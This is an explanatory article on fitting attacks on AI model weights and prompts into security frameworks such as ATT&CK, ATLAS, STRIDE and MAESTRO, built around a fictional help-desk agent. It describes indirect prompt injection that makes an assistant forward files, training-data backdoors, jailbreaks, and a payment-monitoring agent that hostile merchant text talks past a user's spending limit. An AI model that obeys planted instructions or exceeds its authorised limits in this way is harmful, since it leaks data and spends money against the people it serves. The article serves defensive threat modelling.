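# Threat modelling for attacks on AI model weights and prompts within existing security frameworks

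## How catalogues of attacker behaviour work, and what weight and prompt attacks are

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, how they might do so, and what the defenders do about each possibility. To work out how an attack might happen, security teams usually draw on shared catalogues of attacker behaviour, above all ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE has published since 2015. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 survey of security professionals from 325 large and medium-sized enterprises, in which 81% of the enterprises reported using ATT&CK.

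ATT&CK developed around break-ins to corporate networks. AI systems are open to different kinds of attack, in which an attacker alters a model's weights (the numbers it has learned) or plants text that the model will treat as an instruction. Anyone who writes or judges a threat model of an AI system needs to know how fully the existing catalogues can represent these attacks.

An attacker could steal the same folder of documents in either of these two ways. In the first, an intruder finds an employee's leaked password, logs in to the company network, looks around, picks up a second password with wider rights, reaches the file server and copies the folder. In the second, the attacker emails an employee whose AI assistant can search files and send mail. White text on the email's white background tells the assistant to forward the folder to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary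 of the morning's mail, the assistant forwards the folder. This second attack involves no stolen password, malware or movement between machines. The logs show the employee's assistant sending an email under the employee's account.

### One intrusion, mapped

ATT&CK describes an attack in four layers. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, meaning the attacker's goal at that moment, and a technique as the "how". A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. A procedure is the particular way an attacker carried out a technique or sub-technique.

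In February 2024 CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee*, an account of a break-in at a state government organisation. The investigation began after documents about the organisation's users and computers appeared on a dark web marketplace. The intruder had probably obtained a former employee's password from credentials leaked in another breach. The account still worked, had administrator rights and required no second login factor. The intruder connected a virtual machine through the organisation's VPN to blend in with staff traffic. The account could reach a server that held the credentials of a second, more powerful administrator. The intruder also ran four queries on the organisation's directory within 73 seconds, collecting details of its users, its computers and the trust relationships in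 its network.

CISA assigned each step to an entry in ATT&CK. Abridged, the mapping runs as follows:

| What the intruder did | Tactic | Technique, and sub-technique after the colon |
|---|---|---|
| Probably found the first password in leaked data | Reconnaissance | Gather Victim Identity Information: Credentials (T1589.001) |
| Logged in as the former employee | Initial Access | Valid Accounts: Domain Accounts (T1078.002) |
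| Connected a virtual machine through the VPN | Persistence | External Remote Services (T1133) |
| Probably took the second administrator's credentials from the server | Credential Access | Unsecured Credentials: Credentials in Files (T1552.001) |
| Used the second account's wider rights | Privilege Escalation | Valid Accounts: Domain Accounts (T1078.002) |
| Queried the directory | Discovery | Account Discovery: Domain Account (T1087.002) |
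| Logged in to shared folders on other machines | Lateral Movement | Remote Services: SMB/Windows Admin Shares (T1021.002) |

The intruder likely used AdFind, a free search tool, to run those four queries, and this is the procedure behind the directory row. "Valid Accounts: Domain Accounts" appears twice because a method that serves more than one goal can be listed under more than one tactic.

Mapping takes judgement, as CISA's tables show. They list a cloud technique under Lateral Movement because the second account gave access to the organisation's Azure environment, although the investigators found no sign that the intruder had moved there. They have no row for exfiltration, the removal of data, although the documents ended up on sale. CISA does not explain the omission, but it is consistent with MITRE's own account of the catalogue's design, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues,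 2018, revised 2020). The paper warns analysts not to assume that an attacker used a technique unless its use is reported or nothing else could have happened.

### From a research network to a public catalogue

ATT&CK began as a by-product of FMX, a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 inside a working part of its own corporate network to test ways of detecting intruders. The researchers took what Strom and colleagues describe as an "assume breach" approach, supposing that an attacker was already inside and asking how quickly they could notice. In periodic exercises, one team imitated the behaviour of known attacker groups while another hunted for it in the monitoring data. Both teams needed the same list of behaviours, one to write scenarios and the other to measure how much of the list it could detect. MITRE made the first version of ATT&CK in September 2013, for Windows networks,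 and released it publicly in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

Defenders who assume breach plan as though an attacker is already inside the network. MITRE describes lateral movement as the techniques "adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network". The machine an intruder enters first often does not hold what they want, so a defender who has assumed a breach can still catch them before they do harm. Lateral movement is only one of the catalogue's fifteen tactics, and an attack can be catalogued without it.

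ATT&CK began in 2013 as a catalogue of what attackers do after a breach, but it now also covers what they do beforehand. In 2017 MITRE published a companion called PRE-ATT&CK, on what attackers do before they get in. In October 2020, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2020), it retired the companion and added two tactics to the main catalogue: Reconnaissance, and Resource Development (acquiring the means for an attack). The first row of the CISA mapping, for example, is a reconnaissance step that precedes any login. The catalogue's main emphasis still reflects its original purpose. Strom and colleagues describe its focus as how outside adversaries "compromise and operate within computer information networks".

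MITRE has revised the tactics whenever attackers' goals stopped fitting them. It split Collection from Exfiltration because attackers gather data and remove it at different times, and defenders can detect the two in different places. In 2019 it added Impact, for attacks that damage systems or falsify information, since the older tactics mostly suited theft. Strom and colleagues give the example of an attacker who changes a bank account balance in a database. In April 2026 MITRE divided Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026) for that month, which is why older sources list fourteen tactics. So a new kind of attack that fits the tactics badly today may fit them later.

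ATT&CK's level of detail was also a choice. Strom and colleagues place it between high-level models of attacks and databases of individual software flaws. High-level models such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divide an attack into a few broad phases, which gives a defender little to act on. The databases contain almost nothing about when or why an attacker would use a flaw. An ATT&CK technique should be specific enough to pair with a defence and general enough to recur across many incidents.

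### What the design takes for granted

These catalogues are based on three assumptions: that somebody has seen a technique in real use, that its steps happen on machines, accounts and networks whose activity a defender can log, and that an attacker gains ground over a sequence of steps. MITRE qualifies each one.

In its account of ATT&CK, MITRE gives priority to techniques that attackers have used. Strom and colleagues draw most of the content from public reports on persistent, organised groups, and they want to exclude theoretical techniques that are too difficult or not useful enough to attract attackers. MITRE also considers behaviour that attackers probably use but victims do not report. It can include techniques published by red teams (people who attack a system to test it) even if no known attacker has used them, provided they look useful and likely to spread. For fields with hardly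 any recorded attackers, Strom and colleagues say that the same method may produce a valid catalogue separate from ATT&CK, and they give building automation as an example.

Attacks on AI raise the same problem, and MITRE keeps a companion catalogue for them, ATLAS. Ee and colleagues quote its stated sources, which include red-team demonstrations and "the state of the possible from academic research" alongside real incidents. An ATLAS entry may therefore lack the evidence that a reader used to ATT&CK might expect, so a threat modeller should check what the entry is based on.

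The 2020 design required every technique to list a platform, meaning the kind of system the attacker operates on, and a data source that could reveal the technique. MITRE has since rebuilt the logging part, though the thinking is much the same. Version 18 introduced objects called Detection Strategies, as SecurityWeek reported in *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October report 106 "data components" for enterprise networks, including logon session creation, process starts, file access and network traffic flow.

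Recording an action doesn't establish that something is wrong. Strom and colleagues use the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings. Intruders run it to learn about the network, but technicians run it routinely, so an alert on every use would be worthless. Strom and colleagues also accept that some techniques may be impossible to detect.

The forwarded folder is harder to detect than the ipconfig command. There are records of the assistant opening one message and sending another, but records of logins, processes and traffic don't capture the deciding step, when the model processed the planted sentence. MITRE's list also includes application logs, so a company that chooses to keep its model's full input and output could look there. It may still be unable to tell the planted sentence from ordinary mail.

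The sequence assumption is the easiest to overstate. MITRE calls the tactics "unordered" and says that they need not all occur in one intrusion, which is how it distinguishes ATT&CK from the Cyber Kill Chain with its ordered phases. The catalogue does, however, rely on the idea that an intruder's gains accumulate. In the CISA case, each step gave the intruder something the next one needed: a password, a way in, a better password, a map of the network. In 2023, Ee and colleagues wrote that a complex intrusion builds up unauthorised access in phases, while attacks on machine-learning systems could "require relatively little build-up", and prompt injection required no unauthorised access at all. They added that this might not last, since later attacks on AI could become much more elaborate.

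### Weights and prompts

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with input text. Before training, the weights are mostly random. Training runs the model over an enormous amount of text, repeatedly comparing its prediction of the next piece with the actual one and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights to make the model helpful, or to make it refuse certain requests. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes. An auditor cannot open that file and find a line that holds a given rule, because the model's behaviour comes from many weights acting together.

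The prompt is the input that a model receives when someone uses it. Users tend to think of it as the question they typed, but in most products it is a good deal longer. The application puts together the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the user's request, any documents or emails it has fetched, and the results of any tools the model has called. It cuts all of this into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them to the model as one sequence. The model then computes

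P(next token | all earlier tokens; weights),

that is, a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the sequence and computes again. If the resulting text is a request to use a tool, such as "send this email", the surrounding software carries it out. A model connected to tools in this way is an agent.

The formula helps separate the two families of attack. Weight tampering changes the weights, while prompt injection changes only the earlier tokens.

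It also explains why instructions and data reach the model in one stream. Applications mark which parts of the sequence came from the developer, the user or a document, using markers that are themselves tokens in the sequence. Developers train models to give the developer's part priority, but this is only a learned tendency. Every token passes through the same computation and can influence the output, so a model may follow a sentence in an email that is phrased as an order.

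SQL injection is a similar problem in databases. An attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form, and a carelessly built site passes it to the database, which executes it. Programmers can largely prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that it never treats the data as code. No equally firm separation between instructions and data is in common use for language models.

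Strom and colleagues also explain why SQL injection should not have its own entry in MITRE's catalogue. It exploits a software flaw, its many variants do not differ fundamentally in how a defender detects or prevents them, and it fits inside an existing technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application. They give Process Injection, which hides malicious code inside a legitimate running program, its own entry because its core behaviour is distinct enough from related techniques. By that standard, the classification of prompt injection should depend on whether a defender would have to do something different, not on its similarity in name to SQL injection.

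Weight tampering covers any attack that changes a model's weights, whether through its training data, its training process, its files or the memory of the machine that runs it. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data. This may reduce the model's quality generally or create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Weight tampering is an attack on integrity, like the falsified bank balance, but people can't spot the change by reading the weights as they could by reading the balance.

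Prompt injection is input text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types the text, and indirect if the text is in content that the model processes for someone else, as in the forwarded-folder case. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Usage varies, and Ee and colleagues blur the distinction by putting prompt injection under a proposed tactic called "Bypass Guardrails". Separating the two is useful in a threat model because the user's role differs. In a jailbreak, the user is normally the attacker, and the target is the developer's restrictions. In an indirect injection, the user is usually a victim, and the model need not break any rule its developer taught it, since an action such as forwarding a folder is ordinary for an office assistant.

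The families also differ in how long they last and whom they reach. Altered weights stay altered until somebody retrains or replaces the model, and they affect everyone who uses that copy, including people who type nothing unusual. An injected prompt ordinarily disappears with the session, and the next user starts without it. Both statements need qualifying:

- A backdoor reaches every user in principle but does harm only when the trigger turns up.
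- A change made only in the memory of one running server affects the people whom that server handles, and reloading the model from a clean file removes it.
- An injected instruction can outlive its session if the assistant saves it in a long-term memory, or if it sits in a shared document that the application fetches again and again for different people.
- The harm may outlast the attack in either case, since nobody can recall a folder once it has left.

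The families can also overlap. Some systems keep learning from what users type, so hostile input becomes training data. Ee and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. The effect on Tay persisted even though, as they observe, the attackers arguably never had to establish the kind of lasting foothold in Microsoft's systems that the ATT&CK tactic Persistence describes.

### Attacks on AI systems and attacks made with AI

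"AI threats" can mean attacks on AI systems or attacks that use AI against other targets, and the literature on ATT&CK covers both. In *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the AI company Anthropic examined the second kind, mapping onto ATT&CK 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Someone who uses a model to write malware or plan an intrusion still acts on machines, accounts and networks, so ATT&CK has categories for these steps. Such a mapping is good evidence of how criminals use models, but weak evidence of whether ATT&CK can represent an attack on a model.

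MITRE introduced "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques in the October 2026 version, along with a campaign entry on a breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which the attackers used AI.

Ee and colleagues distinguish "effect on model", which covers manipulating a model or drawing unwanted behaviour out of it, from "effect on world", which covers using a model to harm other people or systems. They recommended cataloguing both and recognised that one can lead to the other. For example, a criminal might jailbreak a commercial chatbot, which is an attack on its developer, and then use its help to break into a hospital's systems. The developer has to include the jailbreak in its threat model, and the hospital has to include the break-in in its own. It hardly matters to the hospital whether a model or a person wrote the malware. With the office assistant, one company suffers both effects,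 because the attacker subverts its AI system and damages its files.

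## Describing the AI system before listing threats

A catalogue of attack techniques doesn't describe the system a particular firm has built, so a team that starts with the catalogue can't tell which techniques apply. Poisoned training data, for example, is a pressing worry for a firm that trains on its customers' emails, but less so for one that rents a finished model.

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, sets out the usual order of work as four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail or be attacked, how to respond, and whether the team did the work well. Guidance from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense follows the same order. In *Question 2* of its guide, the team uses ATT&CK only after it has identified its critical assets. The team then sketches possible attacks in its own words before looking up matching techniques,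 and it keeps any threat that matches none. Even the *Condensed Process*, for teams with days rather than weeks, starts with a diagram of the system.

Answering the first question for an AI system takes four steps:

1. List the assets.
2. Draw how data flows between them.
3. Mark the trust boundaries, the places where data or control passes between parts that the firm trusts to different degrees.
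4. State what access each possible attacker has.

### A help-desk agent

Larkfield is a fictional firm that leases office printers. Its developers downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights the maker publishes, and fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on several years of closed support tickets. They repeat the fine-tuning every quarter with the newest tickets.

The agent reads mail sent to the help desk and searches a shared drive of manuals, contracts and customer records. It keeps notes on each customer in its memory and can send mail from the help-desk address. It answers routine mail unattended. For harder mail, staff use a chat window to ask it for summaries and drafts.

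| Asset | What Larkfield needs from it | Trust boundary to mark |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The file is the one the maker published | Public download site to build server |
| Fine-tuned weights | Nobody changes them after training | Build server to the server that runs the model |
| Training data (old tickets) | Honest examples; customers' details stay private | Customers' own words to training set |
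| System prompt (the developers' standing instructions) | Only approved changes | Developers' code store to application |
| Retrieved documents | Accurate, and visible only to the right people | Shared drive, including suppliers' files, to prompt |
| Memory | True notes, kept apart for each customer | Model output to memory, and memory to later prompts |
| Tools (search, save a note, send mail) | Used only for help-desk work | Model output to the code that carries out requests |
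| Credentials for the drive and mail server | Never appear in a prompt or reply | Application to drive and mail server |

A data flow diagram has four kinds of element, as Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, explain: external entities, processes, data stores and the flows between them. Larkfield's external entities include its customers, its suppliers and the model's maker. The application and the model are separate processes. The drive, the memory, the ticket archive and the weight files are stores. The main flows run as follows:

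1. An email arrives, and the application fetches related documents and notes.
2. The application joins these to the system prompt and passes everything to the model.
3. The model produces either a reply or a request to use a tool. The application carries out any request and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The application sends the reply, saves any notes and eventually closes the ticket.
5. Each quarter the build server collects the closed tickets, fine-tunes the model and writes a new weight file.

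The first four steps take seconds, but the fifth happens months later, so it is easily left off a diagram of the running application. It should be included because it connects the two kinds of attack: text that a stranger emails may later help to set the model's weights.

Analysts can choose how much detail to use when describing the attackers. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a protocol for AI agents that make payments, records the attacker's role, the part of the system they can reach, and their access, knowledge and goal. For Larkfield, access is the most useful starting point because it determines whether the attacker can change the weights.

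| Access | Who might have it at Larkfield | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A customer whose tickets enter the next round of fine-tuning | The weights, indirectly and after a delay |
| Build pipeline | A contractor with rights on the build server | The tickets selected, the training code or the finished weights |
| Weight files | Someone who uploads a doctored copy of the base model, or can write to Larkfield's storage | The weights, directly |
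| Query interface | An employee, or a thief with an employee's login | The request typed into the chat window |
| Only content the model will read | Anyone who can email the help desk or place a file on the drive | Part of the prompt |

One person may appear in more than one row. For example, a customer controls a small part of the current prompt and may also influence a little of next quarter's training data. The last row describes the weakest access, but it is available to the most people, and the system they can reach through it can read contracts and send mail.

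### STRIDE on the help desk

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999. An analyst asks which of the six could occur at each element of the diagram.

| Category | Through the weights | Through the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone or something else | A doctored base model under a name close to the maker's | An email that claims to come from Larkfield's IT department |
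| Tampering: making an unauthorised change | Planted tickets that create a backdoor; an edited weight file | A false note in memory; a doctored manual on the drive |
| Repudiation: denying an action that nobody can prove | No record of which tickets went into which weights | A mail log that names the agent as sender, with no link to the email that caused it |
| Information disclosure | Replies that reproduce customers' details from old tickets | A contract sent to an outside address |
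| Denial of service | Weights that produce useless answers | Emails that set off very long outputs or endless searches |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining rights one should not have | A backdoor that switches off the model's restrictions | A stranger who gains the use of the agent's access to the drive |

Weight tampering fits the existing tampering category fairly well. Microsoft (2026) advises protecting training data and weights as firms protect source code, and unauthorised changes to source code are a standard case of tampering. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) redefines tampering for AI as data or model poisoning. The fit is still imperfect. A table from the security firm Sophos lists "Model Trojan" under spoofing and dataset poisoning under tampering, although poisoning a dataset is one way to make a Trojan model.

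Prompt injection is harder to place. "Tampering" describes it poorly, because the hostile email reaches Larkfield exactly as its sender wrote it and nothing in storage has changed. Sophos associates prompt injection with spoofing, tampering and information disclosure. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz interpret elevation of privilege as "alignment bypass", which means getting a model past its safety training. That describes a jailbreak, but a stranger who gets Larkfield's agent to mail out a contract is using rights the agent already has, to read the drive and send mail. Security engineers knew this as the confused deputy problem before language models existed.

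The diagram causes some of the trouble because STRIDE assigns threat categories by type of element (information disclosure applies to data stores, for example), and an agent can be several types at once. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security firm Bishop Fox, describes an agent as a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor. Drawing Larkfield's model, memory and tools as separate elements removes some of this ambiguity.

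Overlapping categories cause few problems if the team has a rule for recording threats. *Beyond the Mandate* records each threat under the first thing to go wrong and treats the rest as consequences. By that rule, Larkfield has one threat, hostile text in the prompt, which may lead to a leaked contract, a false note or both. Without the rule, the team might count the same attack three times, or protect the contracts and forget the memory. The category labels also don't sort these threats very finely. When *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applied STRIDE to a common standard for connecting models to tools, most of the threats fell under two headings, tampering and information disclosure.

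### Layers: MAESTRO

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE needs substantial additions for agents and proposes MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers with a list of threats for each. Larkfield's system would divide roughly like this:

1. Foundation models: the base and fine-tuned weights.
2. Data operations: the tickets, the drive and the memory.
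3. Agent frameworks: the code that assembles prompts and runs tools.
4. Deployment and infrastructure: the build server and the server that runs the model.
5. Evaluation and observability: the logs, and the tests that each new version must pass.
6. Security and compliance: access rules and privacy duties, which cut across the other layers.
7. Agent ecosystem: the customers, staff and outside services that deal with the agent.

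Larkfield would learn from this exercise that its asset table has no row for logs or tests, although Huang lists attacks on both. An insider who could rewrite the test questions might get a damaged model approved, and one who could alter the logs might hide what the model did afterwards.

MAESTRO also has a separate step for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure that runs an agent and plants data in the agent's store, which poisons the next model update. An analyst who checks one element at a time could record the break-in and the poisoning without noticing that the first makes the second possible.

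Huang partly overstates his criticism of STRIDE. He writes that it lacks the scope to address data poisoning, but tampering plainly covers an unauthorised change to training data. A fairer complaint is that a web developer who reads "tampering" won't think to look at old support tickets, but might if given a list headed "data operations". The drawback of a long list is that a team has to discard irrelevant entries, such as manipulation of agents' pricing in Larkfield's case.

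Huang reports no evaluation of MAESTRO. Later papers, including *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), on a network-monitoring agent, and *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025), apply its seven layers to real designs. They show that analysts can use MAESTRO, but not that it finds threats other methods miss.

*Beyond the Mandate* comes closer to a comparison. It used MAESTRO to build a catalogue of 48 threats to the payments protocol, then ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool in which a language model performs a STRIDE analysis, once on each of five system designs. The runs produced 124 threat descriptions, which covered 19 of the 48 threats fully and 13 partly, and missed 16. Counting partial matches, they covered 8 of the 9 attacks that forge or misattribute authority, but only 6 of the 10 that distort the agent's understanding of what the user wants. Two outside security specialists judged all 16 missed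 threats to be valid and distinct. None of the 124 descriptions identified a threat that was missing from the catalogue.

This is moderately encouraging for MAESTRO, but the test compares a finished catalogue with a single automated pass per design and uses that same catalogue as the standard. A skilled person using STRIDE, or several runs of the same tool, might have narrowed the gap.

### Automation: ThreMoLIA

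*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposed reducing the labour of threat modelling by having a language model draft the threat model for applications that contain language models. The tool gathers design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models, retrieves the relevant parts along with lists such as STRIDE and ATLAS, and prompts the model to list threats and mitigations. A separate component then checks the quality of the result. The evidence at that stage was one small trial with ChatGPT, which responded to vague instructions with a question about which framework to use.

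The team has since compared ThreMoLIA with Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool on two deliberately flawed applications. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the 70 known flaws each tool anticipated from a description of the design. ThreMoLIA's best configuration anticipated 65, and Microsoft's tool anticipated 39. Ten of the flaws were in a banking application's AI support feature; ThreMoLIA anticipated all of them and Microsoft's tool none.

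The headline figures somewhat overstate ThreMoLIA's performance. Its best result on the banking application combined the output of two configurations, both given extra project documentation. With only the data flow diagram, it found 46 of that application's 63 flaws, still clearly ahead of the 35 found by Microsoft's tool. The scoring credited every flaw covered and did not penalise irrelevant threats, so it favours tools that produce long lists. Adamov and colleagues also acknowledge that the underlying model, GPT-5, may have seen the applications in training, and they renamed both to reduce that risk. The evidence involves nobody outside the team and covers only two applications.

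Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested three other AI-specific methods on a real firm's system. The system, which resembles Larkfield's, processes customers' emails and attachments with language models and writes reports. They compared the results with a list of ten leading risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. Two of the methods identified prompt injection at every step that used a model, and the third missed it. None of the three identified supply-chain weaknesses, unsafe handling of the model's output or excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its job requires.

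This was one case, and the researchers used their own judgement to match threats to risks. Still, the three gaps correspond to the doctored download, the code that acts on the model's output, and the agent's ability to send mail to any address. A team in Larkfield's position would do well to check those by hand whichever method it uses. A reasonable approach is to draw the diagram, apply STRIDE to each element, and then read through MAESTRO's layers for anything missed. Bishop Fox also expects teams to end up using both methods.

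### Assuming that the model is already compromised

ATT&CK's developers assumed that an attacker was already inside the network. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, similarly advises designers to count the model among the possible attackers, even though it may also be an asset to protect or a control that protects something else. The model should therefore have no access to anything that an attacker should not have, and the surrounding software should check its output as it would check input from an untrusted source.

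Larkfield's help desk couldn't operate if it followed this rule literally, because the agent needs to see customers' records to answer them. A workable version limits access according to whose text is in the prompt, so while the agent handles one customer's email, it can open only that customer's records.

On the diagram, the model now sits inside its own trust boundary, and every arrow leaving it crosses that boundary. Ordinary code checks which records the open ticket allows a search to reach, and checks the recipient's address when the model requests to send mail. Each note bound for memory is labelled with the email it came from, and the application still treats it as outside text when it returns in a later prompt. The same checks apply whether a planted sentence or a backdoor caused the request, which is useful because Larkfield may be unable to tell the two apart.

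Checks on recipients and records would not catch every attack. A model with altered weights could still send the right customer, at the right address, instructions that damage the printer.

The check must also not be another model that reads the same hostile text. *Beyond the Mandate* describes a case in which a user asks a shopping agent for a camera costing no more than $50. A second agent is meant to raise an alarm if a proposed payment exceeds the user's limit, but a change to its prompt has let it accept exceptions that the context seems to justify. The merchant's catalogue states that the purchase may need up to $80 of headroom. The second agent accepts this, the user approves the payment terms because no warning has appeared, and the merchant charges $80. Every signature in the transaction is valid. The proposed remedy is to put the limit in fixed code outside the model, where a merchant's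 text can supply a price but cannot raise the limit.

The most common mistake in drawing the system is to put the model, memory, tools and credentials in a single box labelled "AI assistant" inside the company's boundary. The arrows between these parts then cross no boundary, so the analyst has no reason to examine them. A related mistake is to treat the system prompt as a safe place for secrets. nccdavid gives the example of a prompt that contains an access key and an instruction never to reveal it, but a user may still be able to get the model to reveal the key.

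Teams also go wrong by marking an input as trusted because they trust its sender. A loyal customer may forward a message from someone else, and a Larkfield employee may save a supplier's file to the drive without reading it. The label should depend on who could have written the text.

A diagram borrowed from another firm may be wrong even when both firms use the same model. If Larkfield rented its model through an online service, it would no longer store the weight files, but it would depend on how the provider handled them and would send customers' emails across a new boundary. *Beyond the Mandate* found that the same threat could be absent from one arrangement of a payment protocol, present in another and worse in a third.

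## Choosing a catalogue of attacker techniques

Larkfield's team has listed the threats in its own words. Next it has to match them to entries in a shared catalogue, so that it can look up known attacks and defences and compare its list with other people's. MITRE maintains two candidates. Most security teams already know ATT&CK, and ATLAS is its companion for attacks on AI systems. The division between them became less clear in October 2026, when MITRE added attacks on AI to ATT&CK.

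### AI in ATT&CK versions 19 and 20

MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. The Enterprise part, which covers company networks, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. MITRE mentions new "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" in the release notes but doesn't define the terms. Presumably AI-focused techniques target AI systems, and AI-enabled techniques use AI to attack something else.

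Secondary reports are more specific. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), on a Japanese security news site, reports that the additions include prompt injection and the removal of data through AI agents. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* (Rees), a study aid for security exams, counts nine additions, including prompt injection. That count agrees with MITRE's totals, given the 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques MITRE reported for version 19 in April. The nine aren't all about AI. For example, 三村 mentions the theft of app-specific passwords, which attackers use to get around a second login factor.

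The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* describes several entries already in version 19 that involve AI, mostly as the attacker's tool.

| Entry | Added in version | What the attacker does | Is it an attack on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query Public AI Services | 19 | Asks a public chatbot to gather and analyse facts about a person or company | No |
| Generate Content, with separate entries for written and audio-visual material | 19 | Produces fake letters, job postings, voices or videos, with or without AI | No |
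| Invisible Unicode characters | 19 | Hides code or text in characters that do not show on screen | Sometimes |
| Prompt injection | 20 | Makes a model follow planted instructions | Yes |
| Exfiltration through AI agents | 20 | Uses an agent to carry data out | Yes, if the agent belongs to the victim |

Of these version 19 additions, the Unicode entry comes closest to an attack on a model. It describes how attackers may hide prompt injections in emails or documents by using characters that appear blank to a reader. An analyst could use the entry to record how an attacker hid the text, but not to record what the text did to the model or to classify a prompt injection that was visible.

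Version 19 also introduced Social Engineering as a technique, numbered T1684 according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). Prompt injection doesn't fit well there, although a false email can fool an AI office assistant much as it fools a clerk. MITRE defines the technique as influencing users to do something, and the usual defences for users don't transfer well to models. A firm can train a clerk to phone the supposed sender before acting, but it has to build the equivalent check into the software around a model, because it can't rely on the model to do it.

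MITRE added these techniques without adding any Enterprise mitigations or data components, the types of log record that ATT&CK ties to its detections. Versions 19 and 20 both have 44 mitigations and 106 data components. Any defence or log that MITRE recommends for prompt injection must therefore be one it already listed for other attacks. The existing lists may be adequate, since a firm can keep a model's input in its application logs, and MITRE revised the data component for those logs in version 20.

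Version 19 had 697 detection strategies, the same as its number of techniques and sub-techniques combined. Version 20 has 703 detection strategies and 706 techniques and sub-techniques. The totals don't show which entries lack a strategy, or whether any do, because one strategy might cover two entries. Before relying on a new AI technique, a team should check its tactic and detection strategy on MITRE's site.

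### What ATLAS adds

ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, with tactics, techniques and sub-techniques, and its identifiers begin with "AML". MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for version 2026.07, has 16 tactics. Fourteen of them link to a counterpart in ATT&CK, and the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, have none.

AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can get at a model, such as breaking into the machine that holds it, sending queries through a public interface, or using a product that contains it. MITRE also includes access to the physical place where a model's data comes from, which would cover someone who can put an object in front of a camera. ATT&CK's nearest tactic, Initial Access, is about getting into a network. A customer with an ordinary chatbot account has all the access that a jailbreak requires without breaking into anything.

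AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a particular model. An attacker might train a proxy, a substitute model that behaves like the target, and test hostile inputs on it until one works. The target's owner sees none of these attempts because they happen on the attacker's own computers. MITRE notes that this makes such offline techniques difficult to mitigate. The tactic also includes poisoning the target model, although the victim might reasonably regard a poisoned model as damage already done.

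The dates in the file show that ATLAS has come to resemble ATT&CK more closely over time.

| Date of entry | Tactics |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | AI Model Access; AI Attack Staging |
| January 2022 | Reconnaissance; Resource Development; Initial Access; Execution; Persistence; Defense Evasion; Discovery; Collection; Exfiltration; Impact |
| October 2023 | Privilege Escalation; Credential Access |
| April 2024 | Command and Control (communicating with compromised systems to direct them) |
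| October 2025 | Lateral Movement |

ATLAS and ATT&CK sometimes use the same tactic name with different meanings. In ATLAS, Persistence includes leaving behind poisoned training data or a manipulated model, and Defense Evasion mainly means evading security software that uses AI, such as a malware detector. ATLAS also still has Defense Evasion as one tactic, though MITRE split it in ATT&CK in April 2026. A threat model that uses both catalogues should therefore give each tactic's identifier with its name.

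ATLAS also lists the platforms each technique applies to, which can be predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or enterprise systems. Larkfield could use this list to set aside techniques that apply only to predictive models, such as image classifiers.

The most useful addition for a threat modeller is probably the maturity label, which grades the evidence behind an entry:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works.
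- **Demonstrated:** a red team or a similar exercise has used it against a realistic system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A technique's label doesn't carry over to its sub-techniques. For example, MITRE marks Acquire Public AI Artifacts as Realized but its sub-technique for acquiring datasets as Demonstrated. The label also isn't an estimate of likelihood or harm. A technique could be easy to carry out and damaging but still be labelled only Feasible, because nobody has yet tried it on a victim or because no victim has noticed.

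ATLAS is much smaller than ATT&CK but growing quickly. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, gives the November 2025 totals as 84 techniques (up from 66 in October), 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies. Each case study matches the steps of one attack to techniques, as in the mapped CISA intrusion. Vectra AI describes all 42 as real-world cases, though some may be red-team demonstrations with no victim.

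### The agent techniques

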